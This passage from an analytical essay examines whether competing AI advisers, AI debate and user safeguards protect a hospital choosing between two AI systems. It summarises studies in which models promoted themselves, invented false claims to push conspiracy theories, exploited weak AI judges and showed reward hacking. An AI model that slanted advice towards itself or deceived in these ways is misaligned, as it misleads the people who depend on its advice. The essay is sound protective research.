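- If p is below 0.5, the hospital is about to choose B. By revealing the truth, A's adviser raises A's chance of winning from 0 to p.

Unless p is already 0 or 1, one of the advisers gains by revealing more, so the only stable outcome is that the manager learns the truth. A's share of the contracts falls from 60% to 30%, and the hospital chooses correctly every time, even though neither adviser cares about the hospital. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) proves the general rule that a belief can last only if no adviser would gain by revealing more.

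Their proof requires that each adviser can investigate anything and coordinate its tests with its rival's. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, found that advisers with opposed interests also reveal the truth in a two-way case like this one if they can run separate studies with independent errors. Wu and Ye (2021) found some support in the laboratory in *Competition in Persuasion*, where people played advisers and listeners. Single advisers sent noisy signals and their listeners followed them, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predicted. Two competing advisers, who spoke one after the other, revealed more in total.

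Competition can also make advisers say less. An earlier theoretical paper with the same title, by Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), gives the example of two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or stay silent, and its share of all patients depends on what both companies do:

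| | Rival stays silent | Rival reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company stays silent | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals | 20% | 34% |

A company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay silent and get 25% each, although they would get 34% each if both informed everyone. In this case, patients would learn more if the companies colluded. The problem disappears if each company can also reveal how well the other's drug works, because each would then want to do so.

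A's provider has A's failure logs and B's provider probably does not, so the two advisers could leave the hospital as uninformed as those patients. They are more likely to correct each other about evidence that both can see, such as the results of the hospital's own trial. Adding more competitors may also help. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models advisers who compete to be chosen and can each disclose only the quality of their own proposal. Each adviser discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but approaches full disclosure only as that number approaches infinity.

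### Advisers that partly want what the user wants

The advisers so far have cared only about the sale. A real AI system may also be trained to help its user, so that its interests are a mixture. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked when several advisers like this can serve a user as well as a perfectly loyal one. Their condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' interests comes close to the user's own:

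w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c ≈ u(a, y), with an error of at most ε.

Here a is the user's action, y is the state of the world, u is the user's benefit, and U₁, U₂ and so on are the advisers' benefits. The weights w are not negative and add up to 1, and c is a constant.

Suppose both advisers value the hospital's benefit as much as the hospital does, but each also values a sale of its own system at £40,000. The average of their interests is the hospital's benefit plus £20,000, whichever system it buys. Because the £20,000 is constant, it does not affect which choice is best, so the condition holds exactly (ε = 0) even though both advisers are biased. The paper's example is a doctor who consults several diagnostic models, each biased towards a different manufacturer's drugs.

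Collina and colleagues proved three main results about equilibria, which are situations where no provider could gain if it alone changed its adviser. One covers a user who consults every adviser. If a perfectly loyal adviser could lead this user to the best decision, the rival advisers will leave the user at most 2ε worse off than the loyal one would.

Another guarantee covers a less calculating user, who honestly tells the advisers their own current beliefs and usually takes the best option. The user chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(λ × its expected value), so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. This user also does nearly as well as possible, provided the user's and advisers' knowledge largely overlap. The guarantee allows for the user's mistakes and for imperfect communication.

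In the remaining result, which is the closest to procurement, the user tries all the advisers and then relies only on the best one, as a hospital might after a trial period. In equilibrium, this user is at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly loyal adviser, and the proof needs no further assumptions about what anyone knows.

Suppose the hospital has settled on A's adviser and is losing out because of its slanted advice. Either provider could offer a perfectly loyal adviser instead, and the hospital would choose it. If the situation is stable, neither provider would gain by doing this, so both must like the present outcome at least as much as the loyal one. The average of their interests must then favour the present outcome at least as much as the loyal one. But that average is the hospital's own interest plus a constant, so the hospital cannot be losing out. In practice, B's provider would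 break the arrangement by offering loyal advice, which would win the hospital over and lead it to buy B more often.

To check whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues created 100 AI raters by rewording one prompt, and had them score 1,000 ethical scenarios and a set of films. They compared the scores with those of a simulated "everyday person" for the scenarios and with average human ratings for the films. The best weighted mix of raters had about 52% less squared error than the best single rater on ethics and over 70% less on films. A simple average did poorly, and on films was worse than the best single rater. On real opinion polls, mixes of nine language models also matched individual respondents better than any one model did. The researchers found the weights using the scores they were trying to match, which a hospital could not do, but the theorems only require that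 suitable weights exist.

They also simulated the game in which the user picks one adviser. The simulated providers started with the advice that suited them best and took turns changing it whenever a change would both win the user and benefit the provider. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, going from one provider to two made a large difference. The games were tiny, with at most six providers and nine possible actions, and the providers were tables of numbers, not language models.

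*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users with different needs. Every user gets a similar guarantee if providers can tailor an adviser to each one. If each provider has to offer everyone the same adviser, the advice can be useless to all users, because a provider may withhold a fact from everyone to keep a few from acting on it. In this model, personalisation helps users because it lets providers compete for each of them separately, although it usually raises worries about manipulation.

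### Where the assumptions fail

If both advisers cared only about sales, their interests would average out to a constant and no weighting of them would match the hospital's, so the condition would fail. The earlier argument about opposed interests would still apply. But that argument and the theorems both rely on several assumptions that may not hold for an adoption decision.

Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how each adviser behaves and that this behaviour stays fixed, because retraining a model is slow and expensive. But a provider can change a system prompt in minutes. In *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 appointed itself as judge far more often inside Claude Code than through the API, so a hospital that tested the model in one setting would have misjudged it in the other. Agents that remember past conversations may change even without a new prompt.

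The user also has to be able to tell good advice from bad. In the proof, B's provider gains by offering loyal advice because the hospital notices the improvement and switches. If the hospital can't notice the improvement, B's provider has no reason to make it. Suppose one adviser is right 70% of the time, like the slanted one above, and another is always right. The chance that the slanted adviser gets n decisions in a row right is 0.7ⁿ. The hospital would need to see the outcomes of nine decisions before that chance fell below 5%, and few hospitals buy nine letter-writing systems. If the hospital instead judges advice by how convincing it sounds, it will reward the provider that is best at sounding convincing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, the same pressure made some models less truthful.

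Providers may not reach an equilibrium. According to Yachbes and Tardos, other researchers have proved that it is computationally very hard in general to find an equilibrium among several competing advisers, or to find one adviser's best reply to the others. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires providers to solve such problems and users to draw correct conclusions from everything they hear.

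Collusion would also undo the result, and it could arise without any agreement if each provider learned that an attack brings a counter-attack. A's adviser might not mention B's outages as long as B's adviser didn't mention A's. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when advisers speak in turn, each may stay silent because of what the others would reveal in response. The two advisers may also share an interest from the start, for instance if B's provider resells A's model.

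Finally, rivals will not correct a bias they share. Suppose the hospital could also keep its doctors writing the letters, and training has led every adviser to overvalue buying any AI system by £40,000. Trabelsi and colleagues found a general bias towards AI of this kind. The hospital could not remove the error by consulting more AI advisers or weighting their advice differently. From this bias alone, ε would be £20,000, so the guarantee would allow the hospital to lose up to £40,000 by buying a system it did not need. Adding an adviser with the opposite bias, such as a firm that supplies medical secretaries, could help more than adding another AI company.

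### Debates in front of a judge

In 2018, the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, each trained only to win, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. They hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because a lie would be easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

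Experiments in 2024 on debate between AI models gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on judges with mistaken beliefs. The study had 507 participants and covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false belief about their subject, for example that such aircraft had never existed. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with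 three turns each and up to 100 words per turn. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for either the true or the false statement.

| What people saw or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate improved people's judgement, while the single adviser did not. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups finished only about 9 points apart, which could be chance in groups of this size. For the hospital, the more important figure may be the 42% of people who were still wrong after the debate. In the economists' model, nobody is wrong after hearing two opposed advisers, but real judges have to decide which of two plausible arguments to believe, and the debaters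 here could not prove their claims by running a test in front of the judges.

Voting raised accuracy further, but discussing the debate in small groups did not (accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). A hospital committee might therefore do better to vote before any discussion. Judges who said they were at least 85% confident after a debate were right more often (75%, compared with 61% of all judges), but only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

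The hospital could save time by asking a third model to judge between A and B, but AI judges gained less from debates than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using several copies of one model did not solve the problem. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. Carro and colleagues had instructed these judges to hold particular beliefs, so the figures may not apply to judges without such instructions.

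Other recent results on AI judges are more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped in a format that lets the judge rule both debaters wrong. In one transcript, the judge did so with 95% confidence in each verdict. The hospital should probably also let the judge reject both A and B instead of having to pick one. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

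Researchers have also begun to use debates to train models. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training with a weaker AI judge made answers to math problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

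In most of these experiments, the two sides are equally skilled, and Carro and colleagues also gave both sides the same number of words. A and B may differ in both skill and length. AI persuaders beat expert debaters largely because they could say more, so an adviser that writes sixty pages might beat one that writes two, regardless of which has the better case.

### Whether the truth is more persuasive

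Debate works best if true claims are easier to argue for. Costello and colleagues tested this in the four experiments on conspiracy theories mentioned earlier (3,996 participants in total). Each participant talked to only one AI, so the experiments did not test a debate, but they show how much an AI on either side of a debate could change a listener's mind.

On average, the truth had no clear advantage, whether or not GPT-4o had its usual safeguards. In the last experiment, the researchers used newer models, allowed them to invent evidence and again measured belief on a 100-point scale:

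| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when refuting | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. A provider can therefore build a model that mostly refuses to mislead people in this way, but the other three companies' models did not refuse.

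Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also gave the truth an advantage. It became much less effective at promoting theories, but refuting one still lowered belief by 11.0 points. If the hospital could make both advisers follow such a rule, the one with the better case would probably benefit, though either could still present true facts selectively.

After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and another AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had been before the first conversation. This suggests that a second adviser could undo the effect of a misleading one. But no researcher would tell the manager that A had been misleading, and the manager would know that B had its own reasons to object. A dishonest B might also talk the manager out of something true that A had said, since models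 can promote false claims about as effectively as they refute them.

The truth had two other advantages. In the first experiment, refuting a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promoting one moved only 7% that far. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. After a refutation, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a promotion, it rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which had mostly argued against the theories, it fell by 20.8 points. If people generally apply a higher standard to public statements, a manager who has to defend the choice to a committee may be harder to mislead than one who decides alone.

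### When a second adviser helps

Whether competition helps the hospital depends mostly on how many of the advisers' disagreements the manager can settle by checking. Suppose the decision turns on one disputed claim. With probability q, the manager can find out who is right. Otherwise, the manager believes whichever adviser is more convincing, and the better system's adviser is the more convincing one with probability s. The hospital then chooses correctly with probability

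q + (1 − q) × s.

If the truth has no advantage, s is 0.5. A manager who can settle 80% of such disputes is then right 90% of the time. One who can settle only 10% is right 55% of the time, but would be right 70% of the time by ignoring both advisers and choosing B. To beat 70%, the manager has to be able to settle more than 40% of disputes. A perfectly rational manager would never do worse by listening, but one who is swayed by the more persuasive argument can do worse.

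Now suppose that A's adviser is always the more convincing, even when B is the better system. Then s is only 0.3, because A is the better system 30% of the time. If the manager can settle 10% of disputes, the hospital adopts A 93% of the time and chooses correctly only 37% of the time. A's provider would gain very little by making A more accurate, and B's provider would gain more from a better persuader than from a better product. The manager would have to settle 57% of disputes to choose as well as they would without advice.

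A rival adviser can make checking much easier by showing the manager where to look. In the earlier example, A's report contained 200 claims, five of them false, and a reviewer who checked 20 at random had a 59% chance of missing all five. If B's adviser disputes 20 claims, including the five false ones, the reviewer can find them all in the same five hours. But if B's adviser disputes 100 claims, most of them without good reason, and the reviewer checks 20 of those at random, the chance of missing all five is 32%. The hospital could prevent this by allowing each adviser only 20 objections, which would give B's adviser a reason to use them on claims that will turn out to be false.

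## How far laboratory results carry over to real decisions

Most participants in the persuasion experiments were paid volunteers who spent a few minutes with a chatbot and had little to lose. A hospital choosing between systems A and B may take months to decide and then sign a contract lasting years. Laboratory results would overstate A's influence on that choice if people outside a study ignored the chatbot, soon forgot what it told them or acted differently from what survey answers suggest. They could also understate it, because the volunteers had not relied on the same system every working day for two years, as hospital staff may have.

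### Votes, signatures and donations

Elections are a demanding test of persuasion, since voters hear from many sources and often hold firm views. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, participants wrote which candidate they preferred and why. A chatbot received these explanations and then spent about six minutes arguing for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random.

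Likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020, according to the think tank AEI. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved just over two points towards Trump, Smithsonian Magazine reported. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing candidate by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior researcher on the team, told the news agency AFP that about one in ten respondents in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, compared with one in 25 in the US. In the same interview, carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, he said about a third of the effect remained after a month in the US, and about half in the separate British study of 707 political issues.

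Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not recur in a real campaign. Rand also points out that people may not vote the way they say they intend to. The difference between countries may be the most useful result for the hospital. A plausible reason for it is that American voters had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris than Canadians and Poles had about their candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* similarly suggests that chatbots could have the most influence on undecided people.

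The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes with the persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Donations rose too, but only by 8 pence on average. Participants in the first experiment could also redirect money they had raised for the organisation to another charity. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the organisation.

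Changes in attitude did not predict these changes in behaviour. For each of the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effect on support for the petitions with the effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. The combinations that participants said taught them the most also changed attitudes the most (0.87), but they were no better at producing signatures (−0.15).

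This is weaker evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour than it may seem. The correlations are based on only 15 and eight data points, so their true values could plausibly be as high as about 0.5 and 0.8. All eight strategies also increased signing by similar amounts, which left little variation to explain. And the analysis compares versions of a chatbot, not individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign. Still, the results mean that a provider could not safely assume that the version of A with the most convincing arguments would also win the most renewals.

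### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, the chatbot had people's attention and a single subject to discuss. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot without either advantage. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

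Eight weeks of covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread. If opinions follow a bell curve, the open conversation would move someone from the middle past about 14% of other people, and the covert arguments would move them past about 1%. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 percentage point for the covert arguments. If the three groups were of similar size, each had about 1,050 people, and an effect as small as 0.034 would be hard to distinguish from none.

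The covert chatbot probably had few opportunities to persuade. People use chatbots for recipes, emails and homework, and if economic policy came up in 2% of someone's 200 conversations, the chatbot would have had four in eight weeks. Even then, the user wanted help with something else, so the chatbot could add a remark or two but not the dozens of claims found in a persuasive conversation.

Forgetting may also have contributed, because participants had time to forget arguments from the first week, whereas the open conversation came at the end. But forgetting cannot explain the whole difference. If only a third of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the US election experiment, the remaining 0.12 standard deviations would still be more than three times the covert effect.

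Secrecy itself is an unlikely explanation. The models in the petition experiments were also told to hide their intent, and they still persuaded people. In one version of their conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the usual version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing the intent to persuade makes persuasion less effective, so secrecy should, if anything, help the persuader. But secrecy can still weaken persuasion indirectly, because a chatbot hiding its intent must avoid its most forceful tactics. This may be why the eBook chatbots sold fewer sponsored books when they were told to hide their intent.

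Kalla's result suggests that A would gain little at the hospital by slipping praise of itself into everyday work on discharge letters. A's merits might come up more often than economic policy does, for instance when a doctor complains about a bad letter, but these would still be brief exchanges about something else.

The risk is greater when the manager asks A to compare itself with B. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Here, though, the manager has started the conversation, and its subject is one in which A has a stake. The effect of 0.36 may therefore be a better guide to this case than 0.034, although neither was measured in a real purchase.

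Covert promotion may also work better when it is part of what the user asked for, such as an app recommendation, than when it is an aside about economic policy. In Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, researchers describe their experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot included advertisements in its answers, such as a particular calorie-counting app in a diet plan. Many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions, and some said they had "outsourced" the decision to it. These self-reports are less reliable than Kalla's comparison of randomly assigned groups.

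Even a small effect could be valuable to a provider. If subtle self-promotion raised the renewal rate by 1 percentage point among 10,000 customers, the provider would keep 100 more contracts, and each customer would have little reason to suspect anything.

### The missing effects outside studies

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuasion has had no visible influence. Its influence ought to be visible if AI systems are better persuaders than the best humans and every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. Successful late persuasion should have helped them beat their polls, but the polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

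Tadepalli adds that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied. Foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT also spread little. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli's explanation is that studies test "easy-mode persuasion", in which people volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views strongly and treat the AI as a trusted source.

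The election result is poor evidence about chatbots because it involved advertisements rather than conversations. Many of these advertisements also used altered photographs or scenes too absurd to believe, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Advertising can help a party a little even when the party loses badly for other reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without it. Experts told CNA that some foreign operations may have gone unnoticed, although an operation that reached millions of voters would be hard to miss.

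The text messages are better evidence because they show directly how few people engage. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a firm that works for Democrats reports that over 3 million messages led to about 35,000 conversations. If those conversations had changed votes as often as conversations in the US election experiment changed voting intentions, the firm would have gained about 1,400 votes, or one for every 2,100 messages. A partner at the firm considers this engagement remarkably good, which is reasonable even though few people engaged, because messages cost very little.

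In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for both whether people receive a message and whether they then accept it. They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. AI persuasion could therefore be worth paying for while being too weak to show up in a national result. Newer models may be better at getting people to accept a message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 participants.

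Simon makes a more cautious argument than Tadepalli. He accepts that AI can persuade people and calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold, and he expects these obstacles to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future. Experiments remove the first obstacle by design. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most of them enforce exposure to the AI and leave aside whether people regard AI-mediated outreach as legitimate.

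One reply to these arguments is that uninvited persuasion was never the main concern. *Believe Me*, a newsletter article on the debater experiments, expresses less concern about chatbots that debate people than about whether the systems people use to find information are honest and impartial. Tadepalli limits his argument to political and social media persuasion and does not claim to cover an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Someone could therefore accept everything he reports about the midterms and still worry about A's advice to the manager.

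Another reply is that an AI system could influence a decision without persuading the person who makes it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful misaligned AI could influence a decision maker's allies, constituents and sources of information at once. This is a prediction about more powerful systems, not a finding. In the hospital, doctors and nurses who use A every day might have a similar, more ordinary effect by repeating its explanations to the manager as their own opinions.

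### How an adoption decision differs

A buyer who asks for advice is already listening to the adviser, while political campaigns struggle to get people's attention. This should give A considerably more influence than a political text message has. The eBook readers had also asked for help, and most of them chose a sponsored title when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The manager may discount A's advice about itself, but the conspiracy experiment suggests that warning people about an adviser's aims does not necessarily make them much harder to persuade.

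A manager who has no firm prior view should also be easier to influence, as may have been true of people in Canada and Poland. This applies mainly to first purchases, because by the time a contract comes up for renewal, staff have opinions about A from using it and may be hard to argue out of a bad one. A manager without firm views is also easy to persuade back, so A's advantage may last only until someone makes a good case for B.

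Daily use could make A more or less persuasive. It gives A many chances to promote itself, but Kalla's results suggest that these have little effect. It can also make staff trust A more, which matters when they eventually ask for its advice. Faults would reduce that trust only if staff noticed them.

A long decision process should weaken A's influence, because the effects of a conversation fade. However, the experiments measured fading after a single conversation, whereas the manager can ask A again on the morning of the committee meeting. A's written report also stays on file, so readers can return to it after they have forgotten the details.

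Budgets can limit A's influence, since no argument will get the contract signed this year if the hospital cannot afford A. People may also resist more when a conversation could cost their department £60,000 than they did in the petition experiments, where the effects on behaviour involved a signature or a few pence. But annual budgets can also help A by making the one-off cost of switching more prominent.

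Lawyers and finance staff read a contract's terms before it is signed, and any of them can object. Once signed, though, the contract can give a temporary change of opinion lasting consequences. If A's advice sways the manager for only a month and the hospital signs a three-year agreement in that month, the hospital remains committed for at least 35 months after the effect has gone.

### Professionals and committees

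There appear to be no experiments on professionals who take AI advice about which AI system their employer should buy. In the debater and canvasser experiments, the professionals were the ones trying to persuade ordinary members of the public. These results therefore don't show that officials, managers, doctors or investors are as easy to sway as the public, or that their experience makes them immune.

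The closest evidence on officials is a 1995 questionnaire by Fahey and colleagues. It showed that wording can sway members of health authorities, but it involved no AI, no conversation and no real money. A manager at work would also have more time than the respondents did, colleagues to consult and a reputation to protect.

Evidence on groups is also limited. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, voting improved accuracy but small-group discussion did not. The groups judged facts about little-known technologies, and their members had no budget or manager to consider.

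A simple calculation shows when a committee's vote would protect the hospital. Suppose B is better, five members vote, and A's advice leads each of them to favour A with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least three favour A is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each member of a five-person committee has a 30% chance of choosing A, a majority vote chooses A only 16% of the time, so the committee is much harder to mislead than one person. If each member's chance is 60%, as it might be when A's advice is very persuasive, the committee chooses A 68% of the time and does worse than a single member would. These figures assume that members make mistakes independently. If four members follow the one who read A's report, the committee is as easy to mislead as that person.

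## What limits the influence

Users, institutions, providers and lawmakers can all limit how far an AI system influences the choice between itself and a rival. Users can act fastest, because they can change how they ask a question without anyone's permission. A committee is harder to mislead when its members judge the evidence independently, but someone has to arrange that.

### Requests and warnings

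*Just Ask for a Table* tested four short requests that a user could add to a question. The test repeated the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which the system prompt asked the model to favour certain airlines. Each model saw two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The figures show how often the models recommended the sponsored flight:

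| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and do not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

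The user's request for a table reduced the rate to 1% or less in eleven of the twelve models and to 8% in the other. It also worked better than an instruction from the booking company. A system prompt instructing GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest lowered its rate from 45% to 26%, while the table request lowered it to zero.

The table itself may have contributed little. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well without a table, but nobody tested the table without the instruction. A hospital can't just buy the cheapest system, so its manager would have to supply a different rule, such as the lowest three-year cost among systems with serious errors in under 2% of letters. The models were also given both flights and their prices. If system A has to find the evidence itself, its table can still omit the trial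 in which system B made fewer errors.

Harmful products may be an exception. When a user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, the ten open models promoted a lender in 95.8% of replies and the two OpenAI models did so every time. *Just Ask for a Table* argues that such a user cannot shop around, which leaves the model's safety training as the only protection. That may be right, but the researchers did not test any of the four requests in this case.

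Users can also learn to be more sceptical. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning a few sentences long. It explained that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 each discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The models argued against the participant's view, or in a random direction if they had no clear view.

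The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The average reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the models had not changed people's views much to begin with. Telling participants which side the model would take added no detectable protection. Their general trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could be chance.

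Other warnings have had less effect. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, disclosing the AI's aim made little difference, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce sales in the eBook study. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently in conversations about facts than in ones about political attitudes. The choice between A and B is largely about facts. Orchinik and Rand's participants also read the warning just before the conversation, whereas hospital staff might have had their training a year earlier.

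A warning could even do harm. The experiments did not test whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just resisted both. If A is the better system and presents its evidence honestly, a manager who has been warned may discount everything it says and wrongly choose B.

### A procedure for the hospital

An institution can build safeguards into its purchasing process so that less depends on what one manager remembers. No experiment has tested a complete procedure for choosing an AI system. The experiments in earlier sections support some of the steps below, and the rest are reasoned proposals.

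| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fix the criteria and their weights before asking any AI system or supplier for advice | Reasoned proposal |
| Hide the systems' names from whoever scores their work | Experiments on AI graders, with mixed results |
| Test both systems on the hospital's own cases | Indirect evidence from experiments on trust |
| Take advice from a system with no stake in the choice | Experiments on models' bias towards themselves |
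| Include the cost of leaving in the price | Reasoned proposal |
| Set the date of the next review before signing | Reasoned proposal |

Fixing the criteria early stops A from splitting compatibility into three scores after it has seen the results. The committee may realize during the trial that it forgot something important, so it should be able to change the criteria, provided it records who proposed the change and why. The rule is also easy to break by accident, because the employee who drafts the criteria may well ask A for a first version.

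Hiding names works only if scorers can't identify the systems in some other way. In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, AI graders stopped favouring particular labels when they loaded only the questions and answers. But doctors have seen A's letters every day for two years and may recognise the layout. Someone outside the scoring team should first put both sets of letters into the same template.

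One reason to run a trial is that Warren and colleagues found that sources and confidence indicators stopped affecting people once they knew whether an answer was right. But a trial is expensive. Detecting the difference between A and B takes about 1,500 letters from each system. At ten minutes a letter, that is 500 hours of doctors' time, or £30,000 at £60 an hour. Moving to B would leave the hospital £60,000 better off over three years, so the trial is worth the money only if it has at least a 50% chance of changing the hospital's decision from A to B. If five similar hospitals shared one trial, each would pay £6,000 and a 10% chance would be enough.

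The hospital could get advice from a model made by a company unconnected to either provider, preferably through the API, without a product's built-in instructions. The manager could label the systems X and Y instead of naming them, ask twice with the order reversed, and distrust any recommendation that changes. A debate between A and B, or an instruction to use only accurate arguments, might also help. The hospital should also ask a person who does not sell AI systems whether it needs one at all.

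The hospital should include the cost of leaving when it first compares A and B. In the earlier example, a year of use added £90,000 to the cost of moving away from A. If the hospital thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it will want to leave, it should add £30,000 to A's price, and make the same estimate for B. It can then ask both providers to reduce the cost of leaving, for example by letting it export the doctors' stored corrections or by fixing the renewal price in advance. A person should also approve each outside service that a coding agent builds into the hospital's software, because showing models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce their bias.

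A review has to begin early enough for the hospital to act on its result. If a trial takes three months and B takes eight months to install, the review of a three-year contract must start by the end of month 25. The contract should not renew automatically if staff are too busy to hold the review. A short extension on the same terms would let the hospital keep sending letters until it finished the review.

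### Procurement rules

Public buyers already have to take some of these steps. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement requires authorities to publish their award criteria in advance, and usually the weights too. If a bidder has advised on preparing the purchase, the authority must make sure this does not distort competition, and can exclude the bidder if nothing else works. It is unclear whether A's provider has "advised" a hospital if an employee used an ordinary subscription to have A draft the criteria. The directive is older than the technology, and the provider may not know the conversation took place.

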